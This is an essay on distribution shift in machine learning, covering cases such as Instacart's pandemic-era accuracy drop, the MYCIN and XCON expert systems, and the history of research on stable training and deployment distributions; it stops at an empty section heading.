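# Distribution shift: how machine learning systems fail when their environment changes, and what can be done

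## Training data, deployment and the assumption that they match

Distribution shift is a mismatch between the data used to train a machine learning system and the data it processes once deployed. Developers train the system on examples recorded in one place and period, then deploy it in another place or at a later time. If conditions differ from those in which the examples were recorded, the system's error rate can rise even though the system itself has not changed.

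The grocery-delivery company Instacart uses a model to predict whether a given store will have a given product on the shelf. In mid-March 2020, customers began to stockpile toilet paper, hand sanitiser, eggs and cheese, and the accuracy figure that the company's engineers watched fell from 93% to 61%, as Vanian reported in *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (2020). The model had learned shopping habits from ordinary weeks, and these no longer matched how customers were shopping. After the company retrained the model on more recent data, the figure had recovered only to about 85% by June.

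### Cases, labels and risk

This example illustrates most of the subject's vocabulary. A case is one occasion for a prediction, such as a particular product in a particular store at a particular hour. Its features are the facts given to the model, which might include the store, the day of the week and recent sales. The label is the correct answer. At Instacart, delivery people provide it by marking each item as found or not found. Labels arrive quickly in the grocery business, but they can take years in cancer screening, and in some uses they never arrive. A classifier is a rule that uses a case's features to choose one of a fixed set of answers, usually by computing a score and comparing it with a threshold.

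A distribution states how often each combination of features and label occurs in a given setting. In practice, only samples from it are available. The setting that supplied the training data is the source, with distribution P, and the setting where the system works is the target, with distribution Q. Distribution shift means that P and Q differ. According to *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025), they are the same only if the same mix of inputs turns up in both settings and the same input leads to the same answers equally often. Either condition can fail without the other, so the literature has separate names for covariate shift, label shift and concept shift.

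Developers normally divide their labelled cases into a training set, which they use to fit the model, and a test set, which they hold back to judge it. They hold cases back because a perfect score on the training set can mean little. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, shows this with nearest neighbour, a method that gives each new case the label of the most similar training case. The method makes no errors on its training set, since every case there is its own nearest neighbour.

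To judge a model one also needs a loss, a number that fixes how much each kind of mistake matters. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Others follow the cost of the mistake: in Seldin's example of a fire alarm, a needless call to the fire brigade costs 2,000 Danish kroner and a missed fire costs a house worth 3,000,000. The risk of a model, or its expected error, is its average loss over a distribution:

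R(f, P) = average of loss(f(x), y) over cases (x, y) from P

Here f is the model, x the features of a case and y its label. The formula is the sum of the losses on every possible case, each weighted by how often that case occurs.

The risk in that formula depends on P, so a model has a separate error rate for each distribution. Suppose that an image classifier gets 2% of daylight photographs wrong and 32% of photographs taken at dusk. If four-fifths of the source photographs are daylight ones, its risk there is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 32% = 8%. If someone then moves the camera to a place where half the photographs are taken at dusk, the same classifier's risk rises to 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 32% = 17%.

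### Independent and identically distributed

The standard theory assumes that the training distribution P and the deployment distribution Q are the same. In Seldin's formulation, a learner receives a training set from an unknown but fixed distribution, returns a prediction rule, and then applies it to new cases from the same distribution. Textbooks call this the "i.i.d." assumption, which combines two assumptions, that the cases are independent and that they are identically distributed.

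Independence means that one case carries no information about another beyond what the distribution already gives. This assumption fails at Instacart whenever two customers order the same soap from the same store five minutes apart, because a shelf that was empty for the first is very likely empty for the second. Identical distribution means that every case, including future ones, comes from the same distribution, an assumption that failed at Instacart in March 2020.

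*Lecture notes* (2026), a course text on the theory of neural networks, gives an example of how each assumption can fail. In a data set meant for telling cats from dogs, pictures of toads violate the assumption that examples are identically distributed, and repeated copies of one picture violate the assumption that they are independent. The text calls both assumptions reasonable, since they amount to working with a clean and well-curated data set. That is fair for the data set itself, but a curator can remove only the toads already in the collection and can't control what people will photograph next year.

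### What the assumption buys

What developers get in return is a guarantee of unusual generality. Take the classifier above and suppose that it makes 800 errors on a test set of 10,000 photographs, an error rate of 8%. How far can this be from the true risk? Fix the model before looking at the test set. On each test case it is then either wrong or right, and Seldin compares this to flipping a biased coin whose chance of landing on "wrong" is exactly the risk. The question becomes how well 10,000 flips reveal the bias of a coin. By the usual formula for a proportion, the 95% margin is

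1.96 × √(0.08 × 0.92 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0053

or about half a percentage point. The true risk probably lies between 7.5% and 8.5%.

This argument applies to any model, regardless of how it works, how large it is or whether anybody understands it. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) takes a more cautious route, replacing the usual formula with Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far the average of independent quantities can stray from its expected value. That gives a margin of about 1.4 points for the same test set, whatever the error rate. *Constructing Confidence Intervals for 'the' Generalization Error* (2024) compared many procedures for constructing confidence intervals and found that intervals from a single held-out set were very reliable, though wider than those from procedures that rotate the held-out part.

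The two halves of the assumption are used at different steps, and their failures have different effects. Suppose first that the 10,000 photographs show only 2,500 scenes, each in four nearly identical frames. The classifier gets all four frames right or all four wrong, so there are only 2,500 independent observations, and the correct margin of error is about 1.1 percentage points, twice as wide as before. The estimate is less precise but still centres on the correct value.

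A more awkward dependence can arise between the test set and the model. If a developer tries one method, dislikes its test score, and switches to a neural network because it scores better, they have used the test set to choose the model. The network's test score will then, on average, overstate its performance. Public benchmarks encourage this on a large scale because participants repeatedly submit models to be scored on the same held-out cases. Hardt (2017) points out in *Climbing a shaky ladder* that the classical confidence bounds no longer apply to the resulting scores.

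When the identical half fails, the coin itself is a different one. The flips in the test set had bias R(f, P), whereas the people who rely on the system want to know R(f, Q). The gap between what they want and what the developer measured has two parts:

R(f, Q) − test error = [R(f, Q) − R(f, P)] + [R(f, P) − test error]

The second bracket is sampling error, which the half-point margin covers. The margin does not cover the first bracket, which in the example is nine points, from 8% to 17%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the first bracket as an extra term on top of ordinary sampling error, one that only an assumption about how the two settings are related can control. Using a million test photographs instead of 10,000 would shrink the margin to a twentieth of a point but leave the nine points unchanged. The reasoning fails at the last step, when the reader of a test report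 implicitly substitutes Q for P.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, measured how much accuracy can fall on new data even when researchers try to keep the setting fixed. They built a new test set for CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small photographs in ten classes, taking images from the same larger pool and following the original selection procedure as closely as they could. One standard network scored 93.0% on the old test set, with a 95% interval from 92.5% to 93.5%, but 84.9% on the new one, a drop far too large to be due to chance. Years of reuse of the old test set is an unlikely explanation, because the latest models had had the most opportunity to adapt to it, yet they tended to lose the least accuracy. Recht and colleagues attribute most of the drop to a difference between the two distributions, with slightly harder images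 in the new set. The inference is indirect, since nobody can write down either distribution, but it is hard to see what else would produce that pattern.

Developers often shuffle their data before splitting it into training and test sets. This tends to hide distribution shift, because a random shuffle makes the two sets alike even if conditions changed while the data were being collected. Seldin recommends shuffling in general but makes an exception for data with a meaningful order, such as product reviews over several years, where one can train on the earlier reviews and test on the later ones. *Validation is not enough*, a paper on clinical AI, distinguishes between internal validation on held-out cases from the same source, temporal validation on a later period in the same health system, and external validation at another institution. Temporal and external validation sample some change,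 but only in the period or hospital chosen for the study, and clinical routines keep changing after the study ends.

Some researchers would drop the assumption for generative AI, which produces text or images instead of choosing among fixed answers. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) argues that a good test of such a system uses cases deliberately unlike its training data, rather than cases drawn from the same distribution. A chatbot's replies also depend on its earlier replies, so the assumption of independence fails too. The paper grants that older kinds of system often broke the assumption in use "with only modest harm", which is hard to reconcile with a fall from 93% to 61%.

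### Measures other than the error rate

The plain error rate is a poor guide where one answer is rare. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran a Google system alongside the human readers at two British screening services, where 73 of 9,266 women had a cancer that screening found. A program that declared every woman healthy would have been wrong on less than 1% of them, and useless. Four other measures are in common use:

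- Sensitivity is the share of truly positive cases, here women with cancer, that the classifier marks as positive.
- Specificity is the share of truly negative cases that it marks as negative.
- The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so that 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect ranking.
- Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies: of all the cases to which a well-calibrated model gives a 20% chance, about 20% turn out positive.

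Sensitivity and specificity depend on the decision threshold, but AUC does not, so it can stay the same under distribution shift while they change. Kelly and colleagues had set their system's threshold on mammograms from about 2016. When the system ran in 2023 and 2024, it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. Its AUC was still 0.98, as in the earlier test. If something raises all the scores together, their ranking stays the same, but many more women cross the old threshold. Calibration also suffers, because the same score now corresponds to a different chance of disease. A report that gives only the AUC can therefore miss a large rise in recalls.

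### Attacks, faults and natural change

A system's errors can also multiply for reasons that call for other remedies, such as an attack. An attacker studies, or at least probes, a model to find inputs that it will get wrong. Instacart's customers, who wanted toilet paper, had no such aim. Tamang and colleagues rightly cite adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to cause an error, as evidence that small changes in the data can upset a good classifier. But the damage from natural change depends on how often each sort of case comes up, so it should be measured as an average over the new distribution, whereas an attacker can submit the worst case every time.

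Software faults are harder to distinguish from distribution shift, but a workable test is whether a repair would restore the old inputs. A hospital may adopt a revised data standard, after which a blood value reaches the model in the wrong field or not at all. The patients are the same as before, and *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* notes that correcting such technical errors can be enough to restore performance. In a case reported in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* (de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues, 2023), the share of women whom an AI system would have recalled roughly tripled after a software upgrade on the mammography equipment. This was distribution shift because nothing had broken. The upgraded equipment produced somewhat different images, and the remedy was a separate threshold for each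 software version.

For much of the history of AI, the leading programs got their rules from people rather than from data. A knowledge-based system, also called an expert system, reasons with rules and facts that its builders recorded from human experts. It may have no training set, but its rules still describe the setting the experts knew, and they can go wrong when that setting changes.

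## Knowledge-based systems as fixed bodies of expertise

MYCIN is a good early expert system to examine because its builders recorded in detail how it worked and how they tested it. Researchers at Stanford University developed it in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics for severe infections, often before the laboratory had identified the organism responsible. A doctor typed answers to 50 or 60 questions about a patient, and the program printed a list of likely organisms and a recommended treatment. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the developers' account, its knowledge consisted of about 450 rules and 1,000 further facts in tables.

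### How a rule produced advice

One of MYCIN's best-known rules, put into English, was this:

IF the organism is gram-positive, and it is a coccus, and it grows in chains, THEN there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that it is a streptococcus.

Gram-positive bacteria retain a certain laboratory dye, and a coccus is a round bacterium. The 0.7 is a certainty factor, a number that represents how strongly the conditions support the conclusion.

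The program worked backwards from conclusions. To find out whether an organism was a streptococcus, it collected every rule with that conclusion and went through their conditions. It used other rules to settle a condition where it could, and put a question to the doctor where it could not. If the certainty of any condition failed to exceed 0.2, it abandoned the rule, which spared the doctor pointless questions. Otherwise it multiplied the rule's factor by the certainty of the weakest condition. A doctor who was sure of the first two conditions but only 0.8 certain about the chains would get 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. If a second rule then supported the same conclusion with strength 0.5, it closed half the remaining distance to 1:

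0.56 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.56) = 0.78

The factors came from medical experts. The developers asked them how much more strongly they would believe the conclusion once they knew that the conditions held. In terms of probability, the answer is roughly

CF = [P(h | e) − P(h)] / [1 − P(h)]

where P(h) is the probability of the conclusion h before the evidence and P(h | e) is its probability after the evidence e. An expert who would give streptococcus a 20% chance beforehand and a 76% chance afterwards would supply (0.76 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.7.

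The factor therefore depends on how common streptococci are where the expert works. Suppose a second hospital sees them in only 5% of such infections, though they look the same under its microscopes. By Bayes' rule, the same evidence raises their probability to 40% there, so the correct factor is (0.40 − 0.05) / 0.95, or about 0.37, but MYCIN would still use 0.7.

It is uncertain how much harm this would have done. The developers came to see certainty factors as a mixture of probability and the importance of treating an organism, and they found that four or five grades of strength would have worked as well as a continuous scale. The error in the example is larger than one such grade, but several rules usually contributed to each conclusion, so the choice of drugs might not have changed. The content of the rules and tables mattered more. MYCIN's tables recorded which drugs worked against which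 organisms, and adjusting the certainty factors would not correct an entry for a drug to which bacteria had become resistant.

The IF–THEN form also hid differences between kinds of knowledge. *Major Lessons* contrasts a definition, that all *E. coli* bacteria are gram-negative rods, with a chance association, that left-handed people at one institution have caught *E. coli* proportionally more often than right-handed people. The definition holds in every hospital. Either could go into the program as a rule, and a second hospital could not tell from the rule that left-handedness was a spurious feature.

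### Agreement with experts as the test

The developers regarded MYCIN's competence as expertise captured from specialists, so they tested whether specialists agreed with its advice. They had also considered judging the advice by the organism that the laboratory eventually isolated, but this might be a rarity that no sensible doctor would have expected. They had considered the patient's recovery too, but patients sometimes die after the right treatment and recover after the wrong one. Under the definition in *The Problem of Evaluation*, another chapter of the developers' account, MYCIN's advice counted as correct whenever specialists agreed with it, even if later events proved both the program and the specialists wrong.

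In the first evaluation, five infectious-disease specialists at Stanford reviewed the program's advice on 15 patients with bacteria in the blood and approved of just under 75% of it. Critics objected that the judges came from the place where the program was developed, and that prescribing habits and the sensitivity of bacteria to drugs vary by region. For the second evaluation, the team recruited five judges from Stanford and five from other centres, and approval was again about 75%. This discouraged the developers, who had wanted 90% before any clinical use. But the judges in both studies knew they were assessing a computer, and nobody knew what score a human specialist would have received.

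The third evaluation addressed both problems. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) gave summaries of ten meningitis cases to MYCIN, five members of Stanford's infectious-disease faculty, a research fellow in the field, a junior hospital doctor and a medical student. They added the treatments the patients had actually received as a tenth set of prescriptions. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that a computer was involved.

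| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most judges (of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 42.5% to 62.5% | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 each |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Junior doctor | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

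MYCIN led the best-rated faculty member by only two ratings out of 80, and *The Problem of Evaluation* puts the chance that two judges would disagree about a given prescription at about four in ten. The results support the claim that MYCIN prescribed about as well as the Stanford specialists, but not that it prescribed better.

Using outside judges addressed only half of the critics' objection. Judges from other regions have different prescribing habits, so the study does show that specialists elsewhere found rules written at Stanford acceptable. But drug sensitivity depends on the bacteria infecting the patients, and all ten patients had been in a county hospital affiliated with Stanford. To find out how MYCIN handled different bacteria, the team would have needed patients from a region with different patterns of resistance.

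The 65% also cannot be used to estimate MYCIN's accuracy in any particular hospital. The physician who chose the cases looked for difficult ones, took no more than three with viral meningitis, and included at least one each of the tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial forms. Yu and colleagues argue that consecutive patients would have given a narrower range of cases and a weaker test. Their selection makes sense for testing how much the program can handle, but the resulting mix of cases matches no real setting.

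Yu and colleagues also tested MYCIN while its rules were up to date, and they mention this among the reasons for its success. For one case, the current recommendation was a combination of two antifungal drugs. It had appeared only in recent issues of specialist journals, but MYCIN's rules already included it. The program would keep this advantage only as long as somebody read the journals and updated the rules. The team had largely stopped developing the infectious-disease rules by 1977 and retired them in 1978, the year before the results were published.

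A test of agreement could have revealed that the rules were ageing if the team had repeated it every few years with new patients and specialists who had kept up with the field. But if the specialists had also missed a change, MYCIN would still have scored well. The last column of the table avoids this weakness because it compares each treatment with the organism that the patient turned out to have. Used alone, though, this measure gives higher scores to doctors who prescribe several drugs at once to be safe, as those treating the actual patients had often done.

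*The Problem of Evaluation* divides the development of an expert system into nine steps. Formal tests of performance come fourth, studies in a user community different from the original one come seventh, and plans for maintenance come ninth, together with general release. This order is sensible, since there is little point in maintaining a program that gives bad advice, but it postponed questions about a changed setting to a stage that hardly any program reached. Many systems never got past informal trials at the third step. MYCIN stopped at the fourth, and although its developers had meant to try it on hospital wards, they never did.

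Because a new rule can interfere with old ones, they did advise keeping a library of past cases and rerunning them all after each change to the rules. This guards against accidental damage but can't show that an old answer has become wrong. If conditions have changed, the rerun will even flag the necessary correction as a fault.

### XCON and the work of keeping rules current

XCON, originally called R1, did go into regular service. Its owner, the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation, let customers pick from hundreds of components, so most of the systems it sold were unique. The program took an order, added any missing parts and produced diagrams showing where about 90 components should go. *The Formative Years* (McDermott, 1981) describes how McDermott developed it at Carnegie Mellon University. Its rules had the same IF–THEN form as MYCIN's but no certainty factors. Under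 one rule, the program next checks the panel space if the current step is to place modules in a box, the chosen module is a terminal interface that still needs panel space, and a suitable rack has enough free slots.

In late 1979, six experts examined the program's output for 50 recent orders and found 12 mistakes, which the developers corrected as they went along. People at Digital expected the program to get at least 90% of orders right soon. From May to December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of the orders.

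The laboratory test had probably given a reasonable forecast of how the program would perform in use, and Digital's expectation was too high. The problem reports fell about evenly into five classes, and only three concerned the program's rules or component data. The other two were errors in entering the order and confusion by the person reporting. Three-fifths of 40% is 24%, which matches the test's 12 mistakes in 50 orders if no order contained more than one. McDermott himself attributes the errors to inexperience, since the program had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders. Some real shift may also have contributed, because the average order had grown considerably more complex by June.

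One complaint that summer did concern a difference between settings. The designers had assumed that the program should add any parts missing from an order, but factories assembled what they could from the parts ordered and asked the customer about the rest. As a result, they could not build from the program's diagrams for about a fifth of orders. The developers had the program configure such orders twice, once with the added parts and once without.

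Digital received the program in 1980 with about 750 rules. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that by 1987 the program had 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year, or about 60 a week.

Changes in Digital's products explain only part of this. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, sorted the first 2,500 additions by purpose. About 35% dealt with new types of computer, and about 15% extended the task, for example to the layout of cabinets on a customer's floor. The other half refined how the program handled matters already within its scope. Rule bases seem to need this kind of refinement even when nothing around them changes. Menzies (1999), in *Knowledge maintenance*, cites a project by Compton and colleagues that always needed one more essential change, and treats it as evidence that written knowledge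 may never settle even in a stable field.

At first McDermott corrected the rules himself on monthly visits. By the end of 1980 Digital had formed a group of 12, made up of a manager, five people who worked on the rules, three on the component data, and three on the procedures around the program. Polit, who worked at Digital, recalls in *R1 And Beyond* (1985) that most of those who took over the program were engineers without expertise in AI, and that they needed about a year and much help from Carnegie Mellon before they could manage alone. Digital later trained maintainers with a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system, and warned that a system without updates would quickly become obsolete.

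The changes grew harder partly because of the same feature that had made them easy, which is how the program chooses between rules. At each step OPS, the language in which McDermott wrote it, checks every rule against the current state of the configuration. If two rules apply and one is a special case of the other, OPS chooses the special case. A maintainer can therefore add an exception without touching the general rule. But nobody can tell from a single rule when it will take effect, because a more specific rule elsewhere may take precedence. McDermott also found that piecemeal additions had left redundant rules, and clusters of rules where one general rule would have been enough. When he and his colleagues rewrote the program in 1980, they cut it from about 750 rules to 500 while adding new abilities. He doubted that one rewrite would be enough.

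Digital responded with a new rule language, RIME, short for "R1's implicit made explicit". Its designers wanted the program's structure to show each rule's role in solving the problem, which readers of the OPS version had to work out from the rule's conditions. Digital also divided the rules into modules so that each maintainer could specialise in part of the product range (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, 1993). When Soloway and colleagues assessed RIME, Digital was still using it to write XCON's successor, so their paper discusses the potential for easier maintenance rather than observed savings.

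Wright and colleagues had built a similar program for AT&T's telephone equipment, and some of its products changed almost as fast as Digital's. The timing troubled them most, because new products go on sale on dates that the program's engineers do not choose, and nobody can use the program to order a product until the rules cover it. Even so, maintainers can keep up with a manufacturer's catalogue more easily than with bacterial resistance, because someone in the company decides on each product change and can tell them in advance.

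### Brittleness

A program is brittle if it performs well on the cases its builders had in mind but fails badly, without warning, on cases just outside them. John McCarthy made this criticism of MYCIN in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984). For a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would have died of fluid loss long before the course ended. MYCIN had rules about organisms and drugs but none about how a patient's condition changes over time. McCarthy also entered a sample from a male patient as amniotic fluid, the liquid that surrounds a fetus, and the program accepted it.

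*Major Lessons from This Work* records the amniotic fluid episode and concedes that the developers had no protection against malicious or ignorant users. The developers assumed a cooperative doctor, who would know to replace a cholera patient's fluids whatever the printout contained. McCarthy's examples are therefore stronger evidence about the program on its own than about a doctor using it.

In 1984 Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a project to write down by hand the everyday knowledge that people take for granted, such as that the dead stay dead and that men do not become pregnant. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd argued in *CYC* (1986) that expert systems are brittle because they have nothing to fall back on outside their speciality. They proposed that a program with a large store of common sense could deal with an unexpected case by turning to more general knowledge or by drawing an analogy with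 another field.

Brittleness is different from going out of date, although both cause a program to give bad advice. MYCIN's advice on cholera was inadequate from the first day, and it would have stayed inadequate even if medicine and bacteria had never changed. Going out of date affects the ordinary cases that the builders foresaw. Suppose a common organism becomes resistant to the drug that MYCIN's tables list for it. The doctor answers the usual questions, every answer is plausible, and the program recommends the usual drug, which no longer works. Cyc's common sense would not help, because the missing fact is a recent and local one about a single organism.

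Environmental change can also expose existing brittleness. MYCIN chose from a fixed list of 120 organisms, so it could not have identified a new pathogen. Fixing that would mean adding to the program's knowledge, whereas when a known organism becomes resistant to a drug, a fact that used to be true has to be replaced.

### Rules that people could read and edit

The best defence of these systems against the charge of rigidity was that people could inspect their knowledge. MYCIN's developers intended each rule to be separate, so that a person could understand and change it without reprogramming the rest. They traced the principle to McCarthy, who had argued in 1958 that one should be able to improve an intelligent program simply by telling it new facts. A doctor could ask MYCIN why it needed a piece of information and see the rule behind the question. A specialist who disagreed with a recommendation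 could follow it back to the responsible rule and correct that rule. Retraining a statistical model, by contrast, usually requires new labelled cases, which may not exist yet when conditions have only just changed.

XCON supports much of this defence. Digital had tried and failed three times to automate the task with conventional programs, partly, according to Bobrow and colleagues, because it was hard to see how one piece of code affected another. McDermott's team added the second pass for incomplete orders with virtually no change to the existing rules. After years of revision, XCON configured over 97% of the orders for Digital's VAX-11 computers correctly enough to use. Bobrow and colleagues judged its maintenance expensive but well worth the money.

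The rules were easy to edit, but a maintainer had to know when one had become wrong. The rules often recorded what to do but not why, which made this difficult. One MYCIN rule advised against giving tetracycline to children under eight. The drug discolours growing teeth, but the rule did not include this reason. If a manufacturer introduced a form of the drug without this effect, a maintainer could easily delete the rule, but would first have to learn from another source that it was meant to protect teeth.

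## Why environmental change was long left out of research

While Digital's engineers were changing about half of XCON's rules every year, most research on learning from examples assumed that the concepts to be learned were stable, as Schlimmer and Granger (1986) noted in *Incremental Learning from Noisy Data*. Twenty years later, Hand (2006) found in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* that research on classifiers still assumed that future cases would come from the same distribution as the training data. He suspected that this assumption was wrong more often than right.

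At least four things may explain why researchers neglected environmental change: the environments early researchers chose to study, learning theory, the benchmarks, and the short time most systems stayed in use. There is also some evidence against the claim that they neglected it.

### Fully known worlds

*Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017) divides the history of AI into three periods. In the first, from 1958 to 1984, researchers worked on "known knowns": theorem proving, games such as chess, and planning in toy worlds of blocks where the program had access to every fact. A chess program that has not yet found the best move can find it by searching further.

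Around 1980, researchers took on tasks such as medical diagnosis, where a program must infer a hidden disease from symptoms. They handled these "known unknowns" by listing the uncertain variables, defining a probability distribution over them, and computing the probability of the hidden variables from the observed ones. Dietterich believes that AI has now entered a third period, of "unknown unknowns", in which systems must cope with things that their models leave out.

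The first period fits the explanation well, since the rules of chess do not change during a game. But MYCIN was already handling uncertain evidence in the 1970s. The move to probability did not by itself draw attention to environmental change, because a program can compute the probability of a disease without having a variable for the hospital where it is used.

Dietterich gives two reasons why designers can't escape the difficulty by building a complete model. The first is that nobody can list everything the model would have to include. To start, a car needs fuel, a charged battery and working components, but it also needs to have no potato in its tailpipe, and the list of such conditions has no end. AI researchers call this the qualification problem. Nobody can list all the consequences of an action either, which is called the ramification problem.

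The second reason is that a complete model would be undesirable even if it were possible. Dietterich summarises the theory of machine learning in a rough proportion:

error rate ∝ model complexity / size of the training set

A model with a variable for everything would need an enormous training set to predict anything well, so it is sensible to leave some variables out. This helps explain why researchers long left environmental change out of their work. A model of grocery shopping that ignores epidemics is simpler and, in an ordinary year, probably more accurate, but it can fail when an epidemic arrives.

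Researchers also kept assuming a closed world after they moved beyond toy worlds. In *AI in Open Worlds*, Dietterich (2024) describes an image classifier that he and his colleagues built to monitor stream health by identifying the small animals living in the water. Entomologists collected 100 specimens from each of 54 groups, and the classifier identified about 90% correctly. But the United States has about 1,200 species of freshwater insect, and stream samples also contain leaves and rubbish. In 2011 the team estimated an error rate of about 20% for telling unfamiliar specimens from the 54 known groups. Dietterich considers the classifier unusable until someone solves that problem.

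### Guarantees for one fixed distribution

In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant gave a definition of successful learning that became standard. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must find a rule whose error rate is at most ε. The number of training cases this takes depends on how flexible the candidate rules are, which theorists measure with a quantity d that Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis had introduced. It is the largest number of cases that the candidate rules can label in every possible way. Widmer and Kubat (1994), in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, cite a bound on the number of cases that is always enough:

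m = the larger of (4/ε) log(2/δ) and (8d/ε) log(13/ε)

For rules that separate two classes with a straight line on a graph of two features, d is 3. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and base-2 logarithms, the bound is about 1,700 cases. It holds for any distribution, as long as the training cases and later cases come from the same one.

Theorists had a good reason to start by assuming that the environment doesn't change. Widmer and Kubat point out that tracking a changing concept is impossible if there is no limit on how it can change. If the correct answer for all inputs switched at random between yes and no after every case, no learner could do better than guessing. A theorem therefore requires some restriction on change, and the simplest is to allow none.

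They also report that theorists had begun to relax this restriction by 1991. Helmbold and Long let the concept change a little with every case and asked how much change a learner could tolerate. A rough version of the reasoning runs as follows. To reach error rate ε, a learner needs about d/ε recent cases. If the correct answer changes for a fraction Δ of inputs at each step, the oldest of those cases are out of date by about Δ × d/ε. For this to stay below ε, Δ must be less than about

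ε² / d

apart from constants and a logarithm. With ε = 0.1 and d = 3, the correct answer may change for about one input in 300 at each step. Halving the permitted error cuts the tolerable change to a quarter. Learning theory therefore explains why a fixed distribution was the default, but it did not stop researchers from studying change, and some of them did so within a decade of Valiant's definition.

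### Benchmarks with random splits

Hand quotes Hoadley's warning that in credit scoring, a test sample is supposed to represent the future but is usually a random sample of the present. An improvement that will disappear next year therefore counts as much on the test as one that will last.

Hand argued that many published gains were of the first kind. He took ten data sets at random and compared the best result he could find for each with linear discriminant analysis, perhaps the oldest formal method of classification, which separates classes with straight boundaries. On a data set called Pima, always guessing the commoner answer gives 35.0% errors, the linear method 22.1%, and the best method 19.8%. The linear method thus achieves

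(35.0 − 22.1) / (35.0 − 19.8) = 85%

of the possible improvement, and this was the lowest figure of the ten. Newer methods were competing over the small remainder. Hand thought that this remainder came from fine details of the training distribution, which are less likely to persist than its broad outline.

He illustrated this with loan records from a large British bank in the 1990s. He trained two classifiers, a linear one and a more elaborate decision tree, on every second customer among the first 5,000. He then applied both to the customers he had skipped and to every second customer after that, up to the 60,000th. The tree's mistakes cost less at first, but its lead began to fade at around the 40,000th customer. The loans ran for 24 months, and the bank could not be sure that a customer was good until the loan ended. By the time it had the labels for its first 5,000 customers, it would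 have been dealing with roughly the 40,000th, so the tree would have come into use just as its lead was fading.

This example covers one bank and two classifiers. In a published reply, *Comment*, Stine agreed with many of Hand's criticisms but had expected more examples of complex models failing. Friedman (2006), in another reply titled *Comment*, held that the previous ten years had brought substantial advances in theory and practice. Later evidence from image recognition also counts against Hand's preference for simple models, since the newest models tended to lose the least accuracy on Recht and colleagues' new test set. None of this undermines Hand's objection to random splits, because that objection applies whichever kind of model performs better.

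The clearest measurement of what such tests miss comes from a computer vision paper, *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011). Torralba and Efros first trained a program to guess which of 12 well-known image collections a picture came from. It was right 39% of the time, against 8% for chance, although the makers of most of these collections had aimed for variety. They then chose six collections with labelled cars, trained a standard classifier on each to find images containing cars, and tested every classifier on all six. The scores below are average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high when the classifier ranks images with cars above those without.

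| Test images from | Classifier trained on the same collection | Average of the five trained elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 28.2 | 10.6 |
| LabelMe | 34.0 | 28.5 |
| PASCAL | 35.2 | 22.7 |
| ImageNet | 57.4 | 29.4 |
| Caltech-101 | 96.9 | 39.4 |
| MSRC | 68.4 | 34.1 |
| Average | 53.4 | 27.5 |

On average the score fell by almost half. Torralba and Efros note that a drop of this size would move the winner of the annual PASCAL competition to near the bottom. The losses were uneven, and the classifier trained on ImageNet scored slightly higher on PASCAL's cars than the one trained on PASCAL (36.0 against 35.2).

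In the same test with people instead of cars, classifiers trained on PASCAL and ImageNet scored higher on average on the other collections than on their own, because two of the others, Caltech-101 and MSRC, have much easier test images. On any one collection's images of people, the classifier trained on that collection still beat the average of the classifiers trained on the others.

Anyone with two of these collections could have run such a test, but Torralba and Efros found virtually no papers that had done so. They later acknowledged on the paper's website a few earlier efforts they had missed. Benchmarks are therefore the best supported of the four explanations. The test took little effort and the loss in performance was large, yet a paper could win recognition for a gain of a point or two on one collection without anyone asking how its method performed on another.

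### Too little time in use

Deterioration in a system's performance takes time to show, and few early AI systems were in use for long. MYCIN was never used on hospital wards, and XCON's maintainers changed it so often that nobody could see how it would have performed without the changes.

Academic researchers may have had few ageing systems to observe, but lenders had plenty in credit scoring. According to Hand, lenders replaced their scoring rules every few months because performance degraded as the applicants changed, often after new marketing campaigns. To show the decline, he applied one unchanged rule to several years of later customers, and its error rate rose. Lenders had a commercial reason to rebuild their rules, but probably much less reason to write papers about them.

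### Early work on selection and drift

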